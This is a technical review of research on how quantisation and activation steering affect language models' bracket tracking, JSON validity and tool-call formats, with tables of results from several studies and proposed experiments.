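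Their circuit for nested lists is cruder. One attention head detects opening square brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. Another compares the average with a threshold to decide whether to write one closing bracket or two. The average depends on length, because two open brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200. Gao and colleagues predicted two errors from this design and then produced both. The model wrote too few closing brackets in long nested lists, and too many when an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. In these models, at least, the signal for the right bracket weakens as the output grows, so less damage should be enough to make the model choose the wrong one.

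Larger models don't seem to rely on one simple circuit. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied seven models from the GPT-2, Llama and Pythia families, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to complete lines of code such as `print(str(str(417` with the right number of closing brackets. Up to four brackets form a single token, so the models only had to choose one token. All seven models always answered correctly when one or two brackets were needed, but every GPT-2 model failed every time four were needed.

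Rai and colleagues found that many attention heads and neurons add to the scores of candidate tokens, and that most raise wrong candidates along with the right one. One head in CodeLlama-7b was almost always right by itself, while the full model was right 96% of the time. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying ten reliable heads by a factor of at most two raised accuracy on the harder lines from 0% to about 100%. But in GPT-2 Medium, amplifying five more heads that another method had identified as important reduced accuracy from about 100% to 4%.

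Whether the model picks the right bracket thus depends on the sum of many contributions, and a modest shift in their balance can change the result. Some models have spare capacity, though. In Pythia-6.9b, either of two separate sets of four attention heads was enough to fix the errors. The tests used artificial lines of code, and the analysis assumes that the contributions simply add up.

A modified model can also predict a closing bracket at the right point but choose the wrong type. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a model that gave the closing `>` a probability of 0.547 after the text `< u , v`. Removing two small parts of the model's weights cut this to 0.046, and much of the probability moved to other closing symbols, such as a round bracket. In JSON, the same mistake would put a square bracket where a curly one belongs, and parsing would fail.

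In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) identified a five-stage circuit for matching brackets in Pythia-1B by intervening on the model's attention heads and blocks of neurons. With four types of bracket, the model produced the expected closing bracket only 59.5% of the time, but 77% of its errors were new opening brackets, which were also legal. Among closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first at 86% of positions.

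Intact models also make mistakes with open brackets in real JSON. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models flat lists of records to arrange in nested JSON. With 48 records, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. It often closed a container too early and wrote the following records at a higher level. A Ministral model made the opposite mistake and left containers open. The JSON could still be valid, so a parser would not detect these mistakes.

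The researchers then asked for each record as a separate entry labelled with its full path, so the models no longer had to keep containers open across records. On one set of 24 tasks, the number of records that Gemma put outside the intended structure fell from 333 to 0. This is good evidence that nesting itself caused those errors, but it doesn't show that quantisation or pruning makes nesting fail first. The circuit experiments can't show that either, because they removed or amplified selected parts of the model, while quantisation changes nearly every weight a little.

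### Why does JSON outlast a doubled answer?

Wang and Bagci's comparison between JSON and an answer written twice is a hard test for all these explanations. JSON needs more structural tokens, so compounding alone would make JSON fail first, but the repeated answer was much more fragile.

Compounding doesn't account for the observed exponent of 8, even if the answer is the part most likely to fail and the doubled format contains it twice. If the two copies failed independently, the exponent would be twice that of a bare answer, or about 3. Even 3 is probably too high, because the second copy should be easier to write when the first is already there.

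Wang and Bagci tried four explanations for the fragility they observed, all based on the intact model's confidence. The table shows how well each one fit.

| Measurement in the intact model | Correlation with fragility | Models with the formats in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at each decisive token | 0.46 | 3 of 7 |
| Effect of the format instruction, plus answer margin | 0.67 | 4 of 6 |
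| Margin of the complete output | 0.54 | 2 of 8 |
| Margin of the first answer and the mark that ends it | 0.58 | 0 of 8 |

Output length alone reached 0.36. The format-instruction measure, which is how much the instruction raises the probability of the required output, was a partial success. The other three failed. The complete-output measure had a design flaw, because it added the margins of both copies, which made the doubled answer look safer than it was. Correcting this didn't help, because JSON then had the thinnest margin in all eight models but was not the format that failed first.

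These results show that margins in the intact model aren't enough to predict which format will fail. It is still true, by definition, that a greedy choice changes when another token's score passes the right token's. But a margin measures only the right token's lead, not how much the damage will change that lead. The same damage may disturb an unfamiliar pattern more than a familiar one. Models see a great deal of JSON in training and presumably very few answers written twice with a comma between them. Familiarity would explain the order, but for now it is a guess, and Wang and Bagci leave the question open.

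The lack of partial credit explains why the difference is so large, but it can't by itself explain the order, because both formats had to match their templates exactly. When outputs only had to contain the right answer, the exponent for the doubled answer fell to 1.93, close to JSON's 1.64.

Bracket tracking doesn't help explain these failures either, since a JSON object with one field has hardly any nesting and a doubled answer has none. It is a more plausible explanation for failures in long tool calls and deeply nested records.

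Separating these explanations would require measuring the shift as well as the margin. Researchers could take outputs that the intact model gets right, give both the intact and damaged models the correct text up to each token, and record each model's margin there, as Felicio did with ordinary text. They could then change one property of the format at a time.

| Change | Explanation it would support if failures rise |
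|---|---|
| More fields at the same depth | Compounding |
| Deeper nesting with the same number of tokens | Bracket tracking |
| Unusual punctuation with the same number of tokens | Familiarity |
| A stricter parser on the same outputs | No partial credit |

If margins and shifts fully explain single-token failures, the failures should begin where the shift is largest relative to the margin, whichever row is being tested, and repairing those tokens should repair the output. Khan and colleagues tried this kind of repair on mathematics, recomputing a step at eight bits whenever the four-bit model was uncertain. With 16% of steps recomputed, the model solved 62.7% of 150 problems, compared with 55.3% at four bits and 64.0% at eight, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. For JSON, researchers could recompute only the structural tokens in one run and only the answer tokens in another,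 then compare how many calls each repair fixes.

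## What does quantisation do to tool calls?

How much quantisation changes a model's weights depends mainly on how many bits it keeps for each one. At eight bits the changes are so small that they should rarely affect which token the model picks, while at two bits they are large. Tests on agents give broadly consistent results for the bit width at which models stop working, but much less consistent results for whether the format is what breaks.

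### How the rounding works

A quantiser splits the weights into small blocks, often of 32 or 128, and replaces each weight with a whole number. It also stores a scale for each block, so that the model can turn the whole numbers back into approximate weights. In a simple version with N bits per weight:

```
step    = (largest − smallest) / (2^N − 1)
integer = round((weight − smallest) / step)
```

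Take a block whose weights run from −0.75 to 0.75. The table shows what happens to a weight of 0.41.

| Bits | Values available | Gap between values | 0.41 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.006 | 0.409 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

One unusually large weight stretches the range and widens the gap for its whole block, which is why quantisers keep the blocks small.

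Labels such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K belong to GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. The digit is the nominal number of bits per weight. K marks a family of schemes that also compress the scales, and M marks a medium-sized mix that gives some sensitive weights extra bits, so the real size is larger than the label suggests. In *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (Taheri, Naaman and colleagues, 2026), Q4_K_M shrank an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 16.4 to 5.2 gigabytes, or about five bits per weight.

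Servers often use GPTQ or AWQ instead, usually at four bits. Both first run sample text through the model. GPTQ uses the results to compensate for rounding errors as it goes, and AWQ uses them to find and protect the weights that matter most.

### The same cliff in three models

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) covers the widest range of precisions, with tests of three Polish-language models at six precisions each. The first is the 11-billion-parameter Bielik. Developers made the second, the 7-billion-parameter Bielik-Minitron, by pruning Bielik and then training the pruned model to imitate the original. The third, Llama-PLLuM-8B, comes from a different family.

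The models attempted 67 tasks in a simulated weather service with five tools. The requests were in Polish, but the tool names and fields were in English. One of the harder tasks asked for the weather in Katowice, then for cities within eighty kilometres, then for a four-day forecast for the first city on the list, and then for the average of two days' temperatures in Fahrenheit. A model failed a task if the parser rejected any step, even if the model recovered and gave the right answer.

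| Share of tasks passed | Q8 | Q6 | Q5 | Q4 | Q3 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.806 | 0.836 | 0.746 | 0.537 | 0.716 | 0.045 |
| Bielik-Minitron 7B | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.522 | 0.507 | 0.463 | 0.149 |
| Llama-PLLuM 8B | 0.194 | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.015 |

All three models collapsed between three and two bits, and the drop was much too large to be chance (p < 0.001 for each model). It remained significant after Prejzner removed 20 tasks that shared prompts with one another. The 2-bit files came from three different sources, so one faulty conversion is an unlikely explanation.

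Above the cliff, the models' scores have little in common. The 7B model's scores are flat within the noise. The 11B model passed 54 tasks at eight bits, 36 at four and 48 at three. Nobody has explained the dip at four bits, and its difference from the neighbouring precisions is not statistically significant after correction for repeated prompts and multiple tests. PLLuM scored poorly at every precision.

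The 11B model and PLLuM also failed in different ways. At eight bits, the scoring program recorded 43 format errors and 15 content errors for the 11B model, compared with 29 format errors and 74 content errors for PLLuM. Wang and Bagci's GPTQ results varied between models in a similar way.

### Envelope collapse

The 7B model's main failure at eight bits was a specific mistake in the envelope. The required format puts `call_tool` in the `action` field and the tool's name in the `tool` field. In one task about Helsinki, the model got this right for its first two tools and then changed the format at the third:

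```
second call, accepted:
{"action": "call_tool", "tool": "get_forecast",
 "arguments": {"city": "Helsinki", "days": 4}}

third call, rejected:
{"action": "convert_temperature",
 "arguments": {"value": 2.5, "from_unit": "celsius", ...}}
```

The model has put the tool's name in the `action` field and left out the `tool` field. It chose the right tool, but the parser has no action called `convert_temperature`, so the conversion never runs. Prejzner calls this "envelope collapse" and counted 28 such steps naming `convert_temperature` and three naming `send_weather_alert`.

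**The pruning, the imitation training or the training that followed is a more likely source of this failure than low precision.** The failure occurred at eight bits, the highest precision in the study. On the six English-language tasks that needed exactly three tools, the 7B model passed none at eight bits, two at four bits and one at three bits. The 11B parent passed four of them at eight bits and didn't make this mistake. Prejzner had no 16-bit version of the 7B model to compare, so eight-bit rounding could have contributed slightly.

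It is also unclear whether the length of the chain or the temperature converter triggers the problem, because the converter was nearly always the third tool in these tasks. The six tasks use only three different prompts.

The model had supplied everything the call needed, so a program could repair it. Prejzner added a step that rewrote a malformed envelope once, and the 7B model then passed five of the six tasks. Repair raised its score on the full set at eight bits from 30 to 38 of 67. Repair also recovered five to seven tasks at each precision from six bits down to four, but none at three bits. With repair, the 11B model passed four more tasks at four bits but no more at eight bits.

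The 11B model could also stop producing a valid envelope, but in its case the cause was random sampling. At eight bits, it passed 54 tasks with greedy decoding. When Prejzner sampled its tokens instead, two random seeds gave 49 and 48 passes and a third gave 8, with one malformed envelope leading to another. Counting failures that involved only format errors as passes would raise the 8 to 22, so format errors explain part of the drop. The same seed also did badly at three bits. For this model, an unlucky seed did nearly as much harm as quantising to two bits.

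### Valid answers without a tool call

At two bits, repairing malformed envelopes recovered two tasks for each Bielik model and none for PLLuM. Much of the damage therefore had other causes.

The 11B model failed 64 tasks when quantised to two bits. In 37 of them it gave a final answer at the first step without calling any tool, and a parser accepts these answers because they are well-formed. All but one of them gave a temperature or forecast that no tool had produced, or said an alert had been sent when no tool had sent one. The system prompt contained a sample sentence saying that it was 7.5°C and raining in Kraków. Of the 37 answers, 18 reused the pattern of that sentence, and 15 of those also kept the 7.5°C.

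At two bits, the 7B model's typical failed attempt ran for four steps and about 9,100 tokens, compared with one step and about 1,500 tokens for the 11B model. Many 2-bit failures in both models combined several kinds of error, so the counts can't show which kind came first.

*Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) reports that another model, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly kept its tool-call format when quantised to two bits. In 102 of 120 attempts, every tool call it wrote was well formed, and a tolerant parser could find a call in all 120. But the model usually repeated one call until it ran out of steps, and it solved too few tasks to stay in the study.

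### When the 8-bit model breaks more rules

A less compressed model can follow the format worse. In a separate set of ten tasks, Prejzner asked for a calculation that needed four tool calls and required the answer as a string. The 8-bit 11B model often wrote `{"answer": 46.4}` when the schema required `{"answer": "46.4"}`. Under strict scoring, it passed two tasks, while the 3-bit version passed seven. When Prejzner also accepted correct answers of the wrong type, the 8-bit version passed nine and the 3-bit version still passed seven.

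The same reversal appears in Hu's main experiment, which tested how well models recover when a tool fails once and works on the next try. It compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 20 tasks about customer orders, with five prompts. A task scored zero if the model couldn't solve it even without the fault.

The prompts asked for one JSON object per turn and a plain number as the final amount. Hu's tolerant scoring enforced neither rule. It extracted the JSON from any surrounding text and evaluated expressions such as `200.0 * 0.5` when the model submitted them as the final amount. Hu then rescored the same logs strictly. Each figure below is the 8-bit score minus the 4-bit score, in percentage points.

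| Prompt | Llama, tolerant | Llama, strict | Qwen, tolerant | Qwen, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +27.5 | +12.5 | +33.3 | +31.7 |
| Prose, version 1 | +5.0 | +10.0 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Prose, version 2 | +6.7 | 0 | −8.3 | −8.3 |
| Numbered rules | +4.2 | 0 | −28.3 | −28.3 |
| Terse commands | +28.3 | −15.0 | +17.5 | +17.5 |

8-bit Llama led the 4-bit version by 28.3 points, but with terse commands it trailed by 15 points. The 8-bit model was better at solving the tasks but more often broke the rule that the answer must be a number. It submitted a calculation instead in 30 of its 38 successful runs, compared with 3 of 20 for the 4-bit version.

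The right score depends on the software that will read the output. If the real parser rejects `200.0 * 0.5`, the strict score is the right one. But Hu rescored old logs instead of rerunning the models, so the strict score doesn't include any corrections a model might have made after receiving an error message.

Qwen submitted a calculation in only one of 165 successful runs, so strict scoring hardly changed its results. The prompt mattered far more. With one prompt, the 8-bit version scored over 30 points higher than the 4-bit version, and with another it scored 28.3 points lower. The study used only 20 similar tasks, which is too few to show how common such swings are, but its results are a good reason to distrust a comparison of two precisions that uses a single prompt.

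### Small models and the effect of reasoning

Four-bit quantisation clearly harms the smallest models. Taheri and colleagues compared 16-bit and 4-bit (Q4_K_M) versions of several models on the Berkeley function-calling benchmark. They asked for a JSON list of functions and parameters in an ordinary reply, without the models' built-in tool-call formats. They tested Qwen3 both with and without written reasoning before its answer.

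| Qwen3 size | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.3% → 16.8% | 76.4% → 69.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 82.8% → 80.5% | 82.8% → 82.9% |
| 4 billion | 91.9% → 91.0% | 94.1% → 93.5% |
| 8 billion | 93.8% → 92.8% | 94.2% → 94.4% |

Taheri and colleagues suggest that reasoning works as a form of error correction. That would explain why the smallest model lost 45.5 points without reasoning but 7.2 with it. The larger models lost so little either way that their results can't be used to test the idea. The benchmark score also combines format and content, so it is unclear whether the 0.6B model lost the ability to write the JSON list or chose the wrong functions.

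The published averages for other model families need careful reading, because the 4-bit average for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 counts a category with no 4-bit result as zero. Across the three categories with results at both precisions, this model loses about one point, compared with 21.5 in the published averages. In the same comparison, the 12B version loses nothing, while the 1B version still loses about half of its score. Phi-4 Mini, which is close in size to the 4B Gemma, loses nearly ten points, so size doesn't fully predict the loss.

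In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a broader set of abilities with ACBench, a collection of 12 agent tasks for compressed models. Four-bit quantisation lowered performance on tool use and multi-step planning by 1–3%. The drop was 10–15% on simulated applications, such as text-based games and science experiments, perhaps because small losses compound over many actions.

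On some planning tasks that need close reading and complex reasoning, performance fell by up to 50% for a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model under GPTQ and AWQ, but held steady for the 32-billion-parameter version.

ACBench also compares output formats in its tool-use tests. Compression reduced scores more when models had to answer in JSON than when they could answer in plain strings, most visibly in the seven-billion-parameter InternLM2.5 and Qwen2.5. This supports the idea that compression harms structured output more than other output. However, the result covers both pruned and quantised models, and pruning generally damaged tool use more.

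### Failures that the score hides

Larger and more recent models mostly keep their scores at four bits, but their behaviour can still get worse. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 models, with 9 to 35 billion parameters, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. It used tau2-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer by calling tools. In the telecom tasks the customer has tools too, such as one that turns airplane mode on or off.

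No model's final score changed significantly at four bits. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma's score went from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these calls were to tools that only the customer could use. In one episode, the 4-bit agent correctly worked out that the phone was on a slow network and got the customer to change the setting, but it failed the task because it had made ten calls to the customer's tools during the conversation.

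The benchmark allows ten failed calls per episode, and most episodes never reach that limit. At both precisions, the agent succeeded in 55% of the episodes with at least one failed call, so the extra errors rarely changed the outcome. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores with a limit of two failed calls, the gap between 16-bit and 4-bit precision grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. This is a projection from existing logs, but it is relevant to any system that can't let an agent keep retrying.

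These errors are content failures. Malformed arguments were extremely rare: in the benchmark's shopping tasks, the 26-billion-parameter Gemma produced malformed arguments in 2 of 3,485 calls at four bits and in none at 16 bits.

The 4-bit model mostly made the same mistakes as the 16-bit version, but more often. Of its 1,646 calls to unavailable tools, only three named a tool that the 16-bit version had never wrongly called. Jang and colleagues explain this by thin margins, though they didn't measure them. The 26B Gemma complicates that explanation. At 16 bits it called unavailable tools almost as often, in 19.3% of calls, but its rate rose only to 23.1%. The two Qwen 3.6 models hardly made the mistake at any precision.

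A stable score can also hide format failures. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a tool for running their programs before submitting them. Accuracy did not fall significantly at four bits in any of the four models. The table shows the share of tool calls that broke the required schema.

| Model | 16-bit | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.8% | 5.9% | 3.4% |
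| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Devstral 24B | 76.9% | 69.3% | 96.5% |

Before quantisation, Devstral already broke the format in most of its tool calls, sometimes by writing the tool as a Python function inside its own code. Under four-bit GPTQ it made almost no valid calls, and the share of problems on which it made at least one fell from 8.7% to 1.2%. Devstral could still submit programs without testing them, and over three runs it solved 16 problems at 16 bits and 19 under GPTQ, so the loss of valid calls did not show in its accuracy. Four-bit AWQ slightly reduced the share of malformed calls, which suggests that the quantisation method can matter as much as the number of bits.

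### Which precisions do harm

The grid gives the most that these results support. A dash means that none of these studies tested the combination on agent tasks.

| Precision | Up to 1 billion parameters | 1.5 to 14 billion | 24 to 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | – | no clear harm | no significant harm |
| 4-bit | severe, much milder with reasoning | usually slight for single calls, mixed for long tasks | scores hold, but some models make more bad calls |
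| 3-bit | – | usable in some models, unreliable in others | – |
| 2-bit | – | collapse | – |

The 3-bit row needs the most caution. Both Bielik models were still usable at 3 bits, but Hu's 3-bit Llama did not recover in any of 32 runs with one prompt. In 31 of those runs, it used the correct command to report that the tool was permanently unavailable, although a second try would have worked. With another prompt, it recovered in 22 of 32 runs.

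There is less evidence that quantisation harms format than the grid might suggest. ACBench's comparison of JSON with plain strings and Devstral's results under GPTQ both suggest that structured output is especially fragile. But the larger Gemma models wrote valid calls to the wrong tools, and two different models at two bits produced valid output while doing little useful work. Together, these results suggest that quantisation to four bits or more seldom breaks a tool-call format the model had already mastered, but can worsen one it handled badly.

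This may not carry over to models trained for low precision from the start. Quantisation-aware training applies the rounding while the model learns, so the weights can adapt to it. The losses at four bits could therefore be smaller for these models, but Dong and colleagues left them out, and the other comparisons here don't examine them separately.

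## What does activation steering do to format?

Unlike quantisation, activation steering is meant to change one behaviour and leave everything else as it was. The results for format conflict so far. One vector meant to improve a model's JSON ruined most of it, while another produced JSON without any request for it in the prompt. Some studies of tool calls scored only part of the call, so their results can't resolve the conflict.

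### How to make a steering vector

At a chosen layer, steering replaces the activation h with:

```
h' = h + α × v
```

Here h is a list of numbers, often thousands long. The steering vector v is a list of the same length, and α sets its strength. To compute v, researchers usually collect examples with and without the behaviour they want, run the model on both sets, and subtract one average from the other:

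```
v = mean(h, with the behaviour) − mean(h, without it)
```

If the activation had only two numbers, which averaged (0.8, 0.1) on the first set and (0.2, 0.4) on the second, the vector would be the difference, (0.6, −0.3). Steering with a strength of 2 would add (1.2, −0.6). The vector includes every average difference between the two sets, even accidental ones. If the polite examples are also longer than the rude ones, a vector for politeness may make replies longer too.

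Researchers also choose where to add the vector. Adding it once, at the last token of the prompt, mainly affects how the reply begins. If they add it at every step, it shifts the model's activations in the same direction each time, whether the next token should be a word or a closing bracket.

### A vector for good JSON that broke it

In *From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON*, Panahi (2026) tried to steer Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, towards valid JSON. The model had to find personal information in a text, such as names and email addresses, and return it as a list of JSON objects. Panahi computed the steering vector from 100 pairs of examples. One example in each pair was well-formed JSON with the right information, and the other had malformed JSON or the wrong information. He added the vector at four of the model's 24 layers while the model generated its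 output, and tested this on 500 texts.

Without steering, 86.8% of the outputs were valid JSON. With steering, 24.4% were. His sample outputs show quotation marks in the wrong places:

```
unsteered:  [{"text": "john@example.com", "label": "email"}, ...
steered:    [{"text: john@example.com, label": email}, ...
```

The content survived in this sample, which still has both the address and its label. But the experiment is a poor test of whether steering damages format more than content, because the original model could barely do the task. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong items, was 7.7% before steering and 1.5% after.

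Panahi then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples and tried steering again.

| Version of the model | Valid JSON |
|---|---|
| All layers fine-tuned | 96.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned, then steered | 36.8% |
| All layers fine-tuned while steered | 31.6% |
| Four layers fine-tuned | 67.4% |
| Four layers fine-tuned, then steered | 42.2% |

The article compares all three steered versions with the partly fine-tuned model, which scored 67.4%. The fully fine-tuned model should be compared with its own unsteered score of 96.6%. Steering it after training lowered its score by 59.8 points, about twice the 30.6 that Panahi reports.

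The collapse is large, but the evidence is one author's community article about one very small model. The article doesn't state which of four steering strengths produced the 24.4%. The contrasting pairs also mixed two kinds of mistake, so the vector pointed partly towards valid JSON and partly towards correct extraction.

The most serious gap is that Panahi didn't try random vectors of the same length, so we can't tell whether this particular direction broke the JSON or whether any vector of that length would have. Random vectors did better than the chosen one in *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026), which steered a Mistral model to correct its decisions about when to use tools. The chosen vector produced a net gain of 12 correct decisions, while random vectors produced an average gain of 29.

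### Is syntax beyond the reach of steering?

Panahi argues that steering breaks JSON because it moves a model along continuous scales of meaning, such as formal to casual, while valid JSON depends on exact states, such as whether a string is still open. A fixed vector is the same at every token, so it can't carry that information.

That is true, but the vector didn't need to carry it, because the unsteered model already put most of its quotation marks in the right place. The circuit studies described earlier found that models track open quotes and brackets in their activations. An explanation has to show why steering disrupted this tracking. The steering may have been too strong or applied in the wrong layers.

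Panahi tested his idea by steering for three qualities unrelated to syntax, using 50 prompts for each. Formality and technical vocabulary hardly changed (p = 0.87 and p = 0.85). Helpfulness rose from 1.84 to 2.18 on a five-point scale (p = 0.042), but this could easily be chance, because he ran three tests and reported the best of several steering strengths in each. If steering barely worked for these qualities either, the problem may be the vectors or settings rather than the nature of syntax.

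Steering can also make a model produce valid JSON. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) steered the instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-9B-it on prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Following earlier work by Stolfo and colleagues on steering models to follow instructions, Xie ran the same prompts with and without an instruction to answer in JSON and used the average difference in activations as the steering vector. With the vector added and the instruction left out, the model passed the JSON test 97.56% of the time.

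These pairs differed only in the instruction, so the vector was much cleaner than Panahi's. But Xie also added it at every step with constant strength, which should have broken the syntax if Panahi's account is right.

Every steered reply began with the word "fastjson", which a strict parser would reject, so the scoring behind the 97.56% presumably excluded that word. The test also covers only syntax, not whether the JSON matches a schema or answers the question.

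Results depended heavily on the choice of vector. Xie also steered with single features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate patterns. Automatic descriptions linked three of these features to JSON, but outputs steered with them passed the test 43.9%, 25.61% and 0% of the time. Just adding the word "JSON" to the prompt gave a pass rate of 67.07%. When the rule was to write only in lower-case letters, the averaged vector did better than the written instruction, at 95.56% against 80%. For capitals it did slightly worse, at 65.52% against 70.11%.

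Steering towards JSON can also have no effect. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to switch Gemma 3 4B between JSON and plain text by adding a vector once, at the end of the prompt. This method failed in all ten attempts. The three experiments used different models, tasks, examples and strengths, so comparing them can't show which of these factors determines the outcome.

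### Steering a model to call a tool

Most steering of agents is meant to change their decisions while preserving the format. The simplest such decision is whether to call a tool or answer in prose. In Qwen3-8B, the first token of the reply shows which it is, because every tool call begins with the same tag.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, wrote pairs of coding prompts that differed in a single verb, such as "write", which led to a tool call, and "discuss", which led to prose. They averaged the difference in activations over 300 pairs and added the resulting vector at one layer, at the last token of the prompt. On new prompts that had led to prose, the tag that opens a tool call became the most likely first token every time. Subtracting the vector removed the tag just as reliably.

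In long telecom conversations from tau2-bench, the vector also turned 70% of prose replies into replies that began with the tag. A random vector of the same length changed none of them. But Gong and colleagues scored only that first token in these tests, so they didn't measure how often the model completed a call. vLLM's parser can't use a tag followed by prose or broken JSON.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, checked the rest of the call. They started from the finding that a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations whether a prompt needed a tool, yet the model called one for only 11.5% of the prompts that did.

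The system computes one vector for tool use in general and one for each of four subjects: mathematics, code, search and translation. It picks the subject that fits the prompt and combines that vector with the general one. If a classifier is confident that the model needs a tool, the system adds the combined vector once, at the end of the prompt. If the classifier is confident that the model doesn't need one, the system subtracts it, and in doubtful cases it does nothing. Without this gate, the model called a tool on half of the prompts that didn't need one.

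| Strength | Needed calls made | Unneeded calls made | Calls with valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 11.5% | 14.6% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 14.6% | 97% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 13.5% | 94% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 9.4% | 89% |
| 3 | 36.5% | 10.4% | 86% |
| 4 | 35.4% | 5.2% | 88% |

Steering at a strength of 4 raised the F1 score for deciding when to call a tool from 0.18 to 0.50. Wang and colleagues describe the validity of the calls as stable, but it was lower at every strength than without steering, even though their parser accepted Python-style data when the JSON failed. The exact size of the drop is uncertain. The other rates fit only 25 calls without steering and 39 at strength 4, and no whole number of valid calls out of 39 gives the 88% validity reported at that strength.

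The share of calls with an allowed tool name also fell, from 96% to 74%. With a random vector of the same length, the share was 94%, so the vector's length doesn't explain the fall. The extra calls may be part of the reason. They came from prompts the model would otherwise have answered in prose, and it may be worse at writing calls for those prompts even without steering.

This can still be a good tradeoff for a developer. The model made about three times as many necessary calls and far fewer unnecessary ones, but roughly one call in eight was malformed, up from none.

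### Steering which tool the model calls

Wu and colleagues steered the choice between tools. For each of 15 invented tools, they averaged the activations from two example requests. To move the model from one tool to another, they subtracted the first tool's average from the second's and multiplied the result by 0.7. They added this vector once, at the last layer and the last token of the prompt. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the steered call named the intended tool in 56–78% of the 210 combinations of starting and intended tool. Random vectors produced the intended tool in at most three combinations.

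The design protected much of the format. The prompt already contained the start of the JSON call, up to the quotation mark before the tool's name, so steering could not break the opening. A change at the last layer also affects only the first token directly. After that, the model continues from the new text as it would from any other text.

That continuation often adapted to the new tool. When the user asked for an alarm at 7 a.m. and steering switched Gemma 3 4B to the stock-price tool, the model wrote:

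```
"ticker": "AAPL"
```

The field is right for the tool, but the user never mentioned Apple's shares. Wu and colleagues checked 30 such switches against the schemas and compared steering with writing the new tool's name into the prompt.

| Model | Normal call fits its schema | Steered call fits the new tool's schema | Same, with the name written in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87% | 70% | 70% |
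| Qwen 3 4B | 60% | 23% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 43% | 53% |

Steered calls matched their schemas much less often than normal ones, but most of the drop also occurred without steering, when the model had to continue from an unsuitable tool name. In Llama, the remaining gap disappeared among the 23 cases where steering had switched the tool, so the steering vector seems to have done little extra harm to the arguments. Wu and colleagues didn't count malformed JSON, because they stopped each reply after a fixed number of tokens, which cut some calls short.

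Steering could also damage the tool's name. In 180 trials with tools from a customer-service benchmark, 14 replies began with the first word of the intended tool's name but did not name any tool on the list. Nine joined that word to part of the original tool's name, producing invented names such as `get_all_airports`. In the other five, the intended tool's name began with "return", and Llama continued as if it were writing code. A parser might accept the invented names, but the scaffold would have no matching function to run.

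### A changed decision is not always a repair

Steering can change a model's decision while leaving the output correctly formatted, and the new decision can still be wrong. Li and Li examined this in a setting where the model could answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or decline. They trained a classifier to spot likely mistakes and steered the model only when the classifier flagged one.

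In Phi-3.5-mini, the classifier flagged 200 wrong decisions and mistakenly flagged 93 correct ones. Steering corrected 107 of the wrong decisions, changed 46 to a different wrong action, and left 47 unchanged. It also made 52 of the 93 correct decisions wrong, which is more than half, so the net gain was 55 correct decisions.

The same steering effect can correct a mistake or introduce one, depending on the request. For example, steering might make a model ask the user a question when it was about to search for flights. This corrects a mistake if the user forgot to name the departure city, but introduces one if the request was complete.

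Steering worked better on Qwen3-8B. It corrected 38 decisions, changed 14 to another wrong action and made no correct decision wrong, though only six of the decisions it was applied to were already correct. In these tests, Li and Li compared the model's scores for prepared responses, so the model never wrote a call that a parser could have rejected. A complete test of steering would need to count how often the model both makes the correct decision and writes a valid call, because an agent needs both.

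### Steering for refusal or honesty

Safety researchers mostly want to steer for behaviors unrelated to format, such as refusing harmful requests or answering honestly. None of the experiments above measured how often JSON or tool calls remained valid after steering for either behavior.

The closest evidence comes from steering models to use fewer tools. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) had models write a heading such as "Reasoning" or "Code" before each step. They computed a vector from the difference between reasoning headings and tool headings, and added it only where a heading began. On mathematics problems, this cut a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's tool calls from 1.55 to 0.13 per problem, while its accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.4%.

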